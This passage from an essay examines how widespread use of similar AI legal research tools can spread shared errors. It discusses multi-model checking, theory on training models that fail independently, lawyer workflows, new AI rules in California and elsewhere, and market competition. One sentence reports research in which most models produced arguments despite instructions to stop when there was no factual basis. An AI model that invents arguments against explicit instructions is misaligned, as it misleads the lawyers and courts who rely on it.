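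Uniformity is most valuable on settled law. If a statute allows ten days to seek permission to appeal, every lawyer should say ten days, and anybody can check a tool's answer against the statute. On an open question, no court has made a binding ruling and competent lawyers can disagree. Their agreement is useful evidence only if they reached it separately. If they all took the answer from one tool, they have in effect settled the question by adopting its default before any court heard argument.

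The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments were consistent partly because, unlike people, they did not balance law against justice. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded legal rules. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Newer models may do better, but where the law calls for balance, agreement among models like these would be a poor reason to trust their decisions.

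Models can also take different sides on an open question. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner discusses the old debate over whether people ought to keep a contract because it is a promise or are free to break it and pay damages, and argues that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal technology, but the argument doesn't depend on which product a lawyer buys. A court that gave all its judges the same model could favour one side of the debate without anybody arguing for it.

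In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) think that language models are not yet fit for any use in judges' chambers. They argue, in a passage quoted by Nielsen and colleagues, that a judgment's authority depends on social practices as well as on how closely it resembles a reasoned opinion. Posner would leave close calls to people for a similar reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

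In practice, it can be hard to tell which questions are settled. In the invented price-fixing suit, the scope of the pass-through defence looked settled because three tools overstated the same decision. A firm that used AI freely for settled law and carefully for open questions would have wrongly treated this question as settled. Somebody has to check independently of the tool whether a point is settled.

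### Using more than one model

Models bought from different vendors still share much of their training data. In the experiment with scientific papers, even the best mixture of models had 55% of the average model's excess overlap. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* found something similar when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro graded legal reasoning. All three ranked the three test conditions in the same order, but their scores for individual cases correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average score from three human graders.

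The paper concludes that the models were following a shared pattern of their own. That may be right, but the human graders barely agreed with each other about how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their average was therefore an unreliable standard on that point, and no grader could have matched it closely. The study gives a reason not to treat agreement among three models as confirmation, but it doesn't show that the people were right.

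A second model is more useful if its disagreement sends a question to a person. In the test by Demir described earlier, accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model agreed halved the wrong citations but created more unnecessary reviews. The second was a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Demir scores each arrangement like this:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

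Let k be how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Measured in unnecessary reviews, the total harm per 100 questions is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. The pair is therefore better if k is more than about 1.1, which it nearly always is in law. With k at 10, the best arrangement for most pairs sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. That much review would be worthwhile for an appeal brief but would remove much of the time saved on routine work.

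Neither model in this test had to find the cases. Varying the search and the document collection is a better remedy for omissions than adding a second model, which can't use a case it never receives. The evidence comes from Mart's comparison of older databases, and the benefit may be smaller now that products use results from further down the list. A firm could measure the benefit cheaply by running the same questions through two collections and having a lawyer count the useful cases that only one supplied.

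### Can developers train models that fail separately?

Cohen and colleagues study whether a developer can use one set of training data to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The models give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a claim is sound. If one trained model has a chance q of getting a particular case wrong, the aim is to make the chance that all k models get it wrong much smaller than q.

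Cohen and colleagues' first theorem concerns gaps in the data. Suppose one unusual kind of sound claim makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, and a developer trains on 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that the data contain no such claim. All the models may then reject it, however many the developer trains. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900. They prove that for some problems, whatever the training method, the amount of data has to grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the rate of joint failure the developer will accept.

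The second theorem is more hopeful. Training usually involves random choices that depend on a seed. Suppose that a method is stable, so that training with the same seed on two different datasets gives the same answer to a case, except with probability ρ at most. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that k models trained with separate seeds all fail is no more than:

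(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Stability helps to produce variety because errors then depend mainly on the seed, which a developer can easily change, and hardly at all on the dataset.

The guarantee is weaker than it appears from the formula. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, all three models fail together at most 2.7% of the time, but this bound holds for only 90% of datasets. On the other 10% they might always fail together, so the overall bound on joint failure is about 12%, which is no better than using one model. Lowering ρ to 0.01% improves the overall bound to about 1.9%, but requires about 10,000 times as much data, because the data needed grows roughly with 1/ρ².

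Training three models on separate datasets would give a joint failure rate of 0.1%, using only three times as much data as one model. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data unless a developer needs stability for another reason. They also discuss an earlier result that two models trained on separate halves of a fixed dataset can fail together less often than one model trained on all of it fails, even though each of the two is less accurate.

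These results assume independent training examples, and some also assume that a perfect rule exists. They don't cover models that write text. Most legal AI tools share a pretrained model with other products, a case Cohen and colleagues leave for future work. Splitting the data would also be awkward in law, because a model trained on only half of the precedents would lack the other half until a search supplied them. By analogy, a lawyer who asks one tool the same question three times may catch a random slip, but is unlikely to uncover a gap in what the model learned.

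### Changing how lawyers work

Everhard and Nuara advise lawyers to ask a model for the strongest argument against the obvious answer, but they admit that no prompt will solve the problem. The newspaper-essay experiment supports both points, since models gave more varied answers on request but still missed many of the arguments that only one person had made. The tool also has to search again, or the model will look for opposing authorities only among the documents it retrieved for the original answer. A model may also supply an argument when no good one exists. Demir cites research in which most models produced arguments despite instructions to stop if they had no factual basis.

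Forming a view before consulting the model protects a lawyer's judgment from being pulled towards the model's answer. Nielsen and colleagues warn that seeing any single answer, even a random one, can have this effect. They cite an experiment with judges and students in which an arbitrary number influenced the sentences they chose at least as much as precedent did. A lawyer who first writes down an answer and a few authorities has something to compare with the tool's answer. The doctors whose diagnoses combined so well with models' had also worked without seeing the models' answers. No comparable experiment seems to exist in law, but the mechanism is plausible, and for a narrow question this step might take half an hour.

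Everhard and Nuara recommend a similar routine for junior lawyers, who would analyse a problem without AI, compare their work with the model's, and then take both to a senior lawyer. The routine is meant for training, but it would also preserve independent research. Nielsen and colleagues suggest software that displays several answers side by side and highlights where they overlap. This would help a judge see that a model's answer varies, but it could backfire when the answers share a mistake, because the software would highlight the mistake as a point of agreement.

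Keeping some reviewers without AI could have a large effect even if they are less accurate. In the earlier example of four readers whose errors had a correlation of 0.6, the first three reduced 1,000 mistakes to 50, and the fourth reduced them only to 41. If the fourth reader's errors were independent, only 5 would remain. Even an independent reader who overlooked 30% of mistakes would leave only 15. These are best cases, because some mistakes are hard for everybody to find. A reviewer who only checks the citations in a brief won't find a missing case, so at least one person needs to search from scratch.

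Joint testing of common tools shows users where to be careful without changing how they work. If testers found that CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé all overstated the same decision, the companies could correct the error and lawyers could warn the court before it became precedent. Tests of commercial AI systems in other fields have found many shared failures like this, so the method works where the right answers are known. Demir adds that scoring only accuracy rewards guessing, so tests of legal tools should also report how many citations a tool gives for questions with no suitable authority, and how many answerable questions it declines.

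### What the rules require

California has gone further than most American states. Its governor approved *Senate Bill No. 574* (California Legislature, 2026) on 30 September, and *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) summarises its requirements. The State Bar of California, which regulates the state's lawyers, has also published *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes a California court rule and a Texas proposal that Demir describes, and a federal ruling and an American Bar Association (ABA) opinion that Everhard and Nuara summarise.

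| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 574 | In force from January 2027 | Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI and must personally verify every citation they file |
| California court rule 10.430 | In force since September 2025 | Courts must have AI policies that address invented output |
| California conduct rules | Proposed | Lawyers must check that no authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context |
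| Texas procedural rules | Preliminary approval | Anyone who signs a filing vouches that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
| Sixth Circuit ruling | Decided | Lawyers may cite only what they have personally read and verified |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Issued in July 2024 | Six existing duties, including competence and supervision, apply to AI |

The second round of public comment on California's conduct rules closed in August, and the State Bar of California notes that the state's Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. On 31 October, the New York State Bar Association approved its 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has sections on competence, reliability and verification. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the ABA's model rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls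 For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

The requirements in the table respond to a problem that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes as lawyers and judges carelessly relying on wrong output. None of them addresses mistakes that lawyers share. A lawyer whose citations are all accurate complies even if a hundred other briefs rely on the same four decisions.

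The duty to verify could still do a lot to prevent shared errors. If both lawyers in the price-fixing suit read the overstated decision, each has a separate chance to notice the problem. California's proposed ban on misstated authorities would cover that mistake directly, whereas a rule against fabrication might not. The benefit depends on the lawyers reading the decision themselves, because if they ask similar tools whether it supports the brief, those tools could miss the same problem.

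Requiring lawyers to verify citations doesn't catch omitted cases, because there is no citation to check. Lawyers must also disclose binding authority against their client, but only if they know of it. Senate Bill 574 comes closest to protecting independence in its rules for arbitrators. They may not delegate any part of a decision to generative AI, and they may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties. These rules keep a person's judgment in each decision, but the arbitrator may still read two briefs that came from the same model.

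Rules for individual lawyers have limited effect, because no lawyer can see how often a tool's mistake appears in other people's work. Regulators could require vendors to disclose which models they use, or pay for joint tests of the main products and publish the results. Testing seems the better choice, since products built on different models can still make the same mistakes.

### Would competition restore variety?

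If AI makes ordinary legal work uniform, lawyers who offer something different should be able to charge more. Ng (2026), in *AI is compressing legal work but increasing the value of divergence*, compares this uniformity to a navigation app sending every driver down the same side street, causing a new traffic jam. Ng warns of "synthetic consensus" and expects firms to compete on judgment that departs from it. Everhard and Nuara make much the same case in their Thomson Reuters Institute article, and add that a lawyer may be tempted to drop a better but less common argument because it sounds unusual beside the model's answer.

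All three have a commercial interest in being right. Ng is a partner at the large law firm Ashurst, and Everhard and Nuara have their own firm. They offer anecdotes, such as one about a client whose AI-generated comments nearly broke a deal, but no figures on what clients pay for distinctive advice or whether it gets better results.

Competition may work less well in law than in the traffic example because a client rarely learns what a different argument would have achieved, whereas a driver sees the jam within minutes and can try another road the next day. If even law professors prefer AI answers, many clients will probably be satisfied with them too. Raghavan's model suggests that competition also does little to reduce similarity between briefs in unrelated cases.

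Clients in large mergers and high-stakes lawsuits can pay for a second line of research, so variety will probably survive there. Everhard and Nuara recommend this kind of division, with AI handling routine documents and experts directing the most valuable work. But a small dispute can set as binding a precedent as a large one, and in the Wikipedia experiment, Wikipedia's influence was strongest in a busy court whose judges had little help.

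Everhard and Nuara suggest that each firm record its characteristic arguments and deal structures and build them into its AI systems. This could increase variety between firms but reduce it among the lawyers within each firm, and a firm's mistakes would then spread to all its clients.

Courts have a stronger reason than most clients to arrange independent research, because they bear the consequences when both sides make the same mistake. A judge with two clerks could ask one to research an open question without AI and without reading the other's memo. This would take some of the clerk's time but wouldn't depend on the lawyers' incentives.
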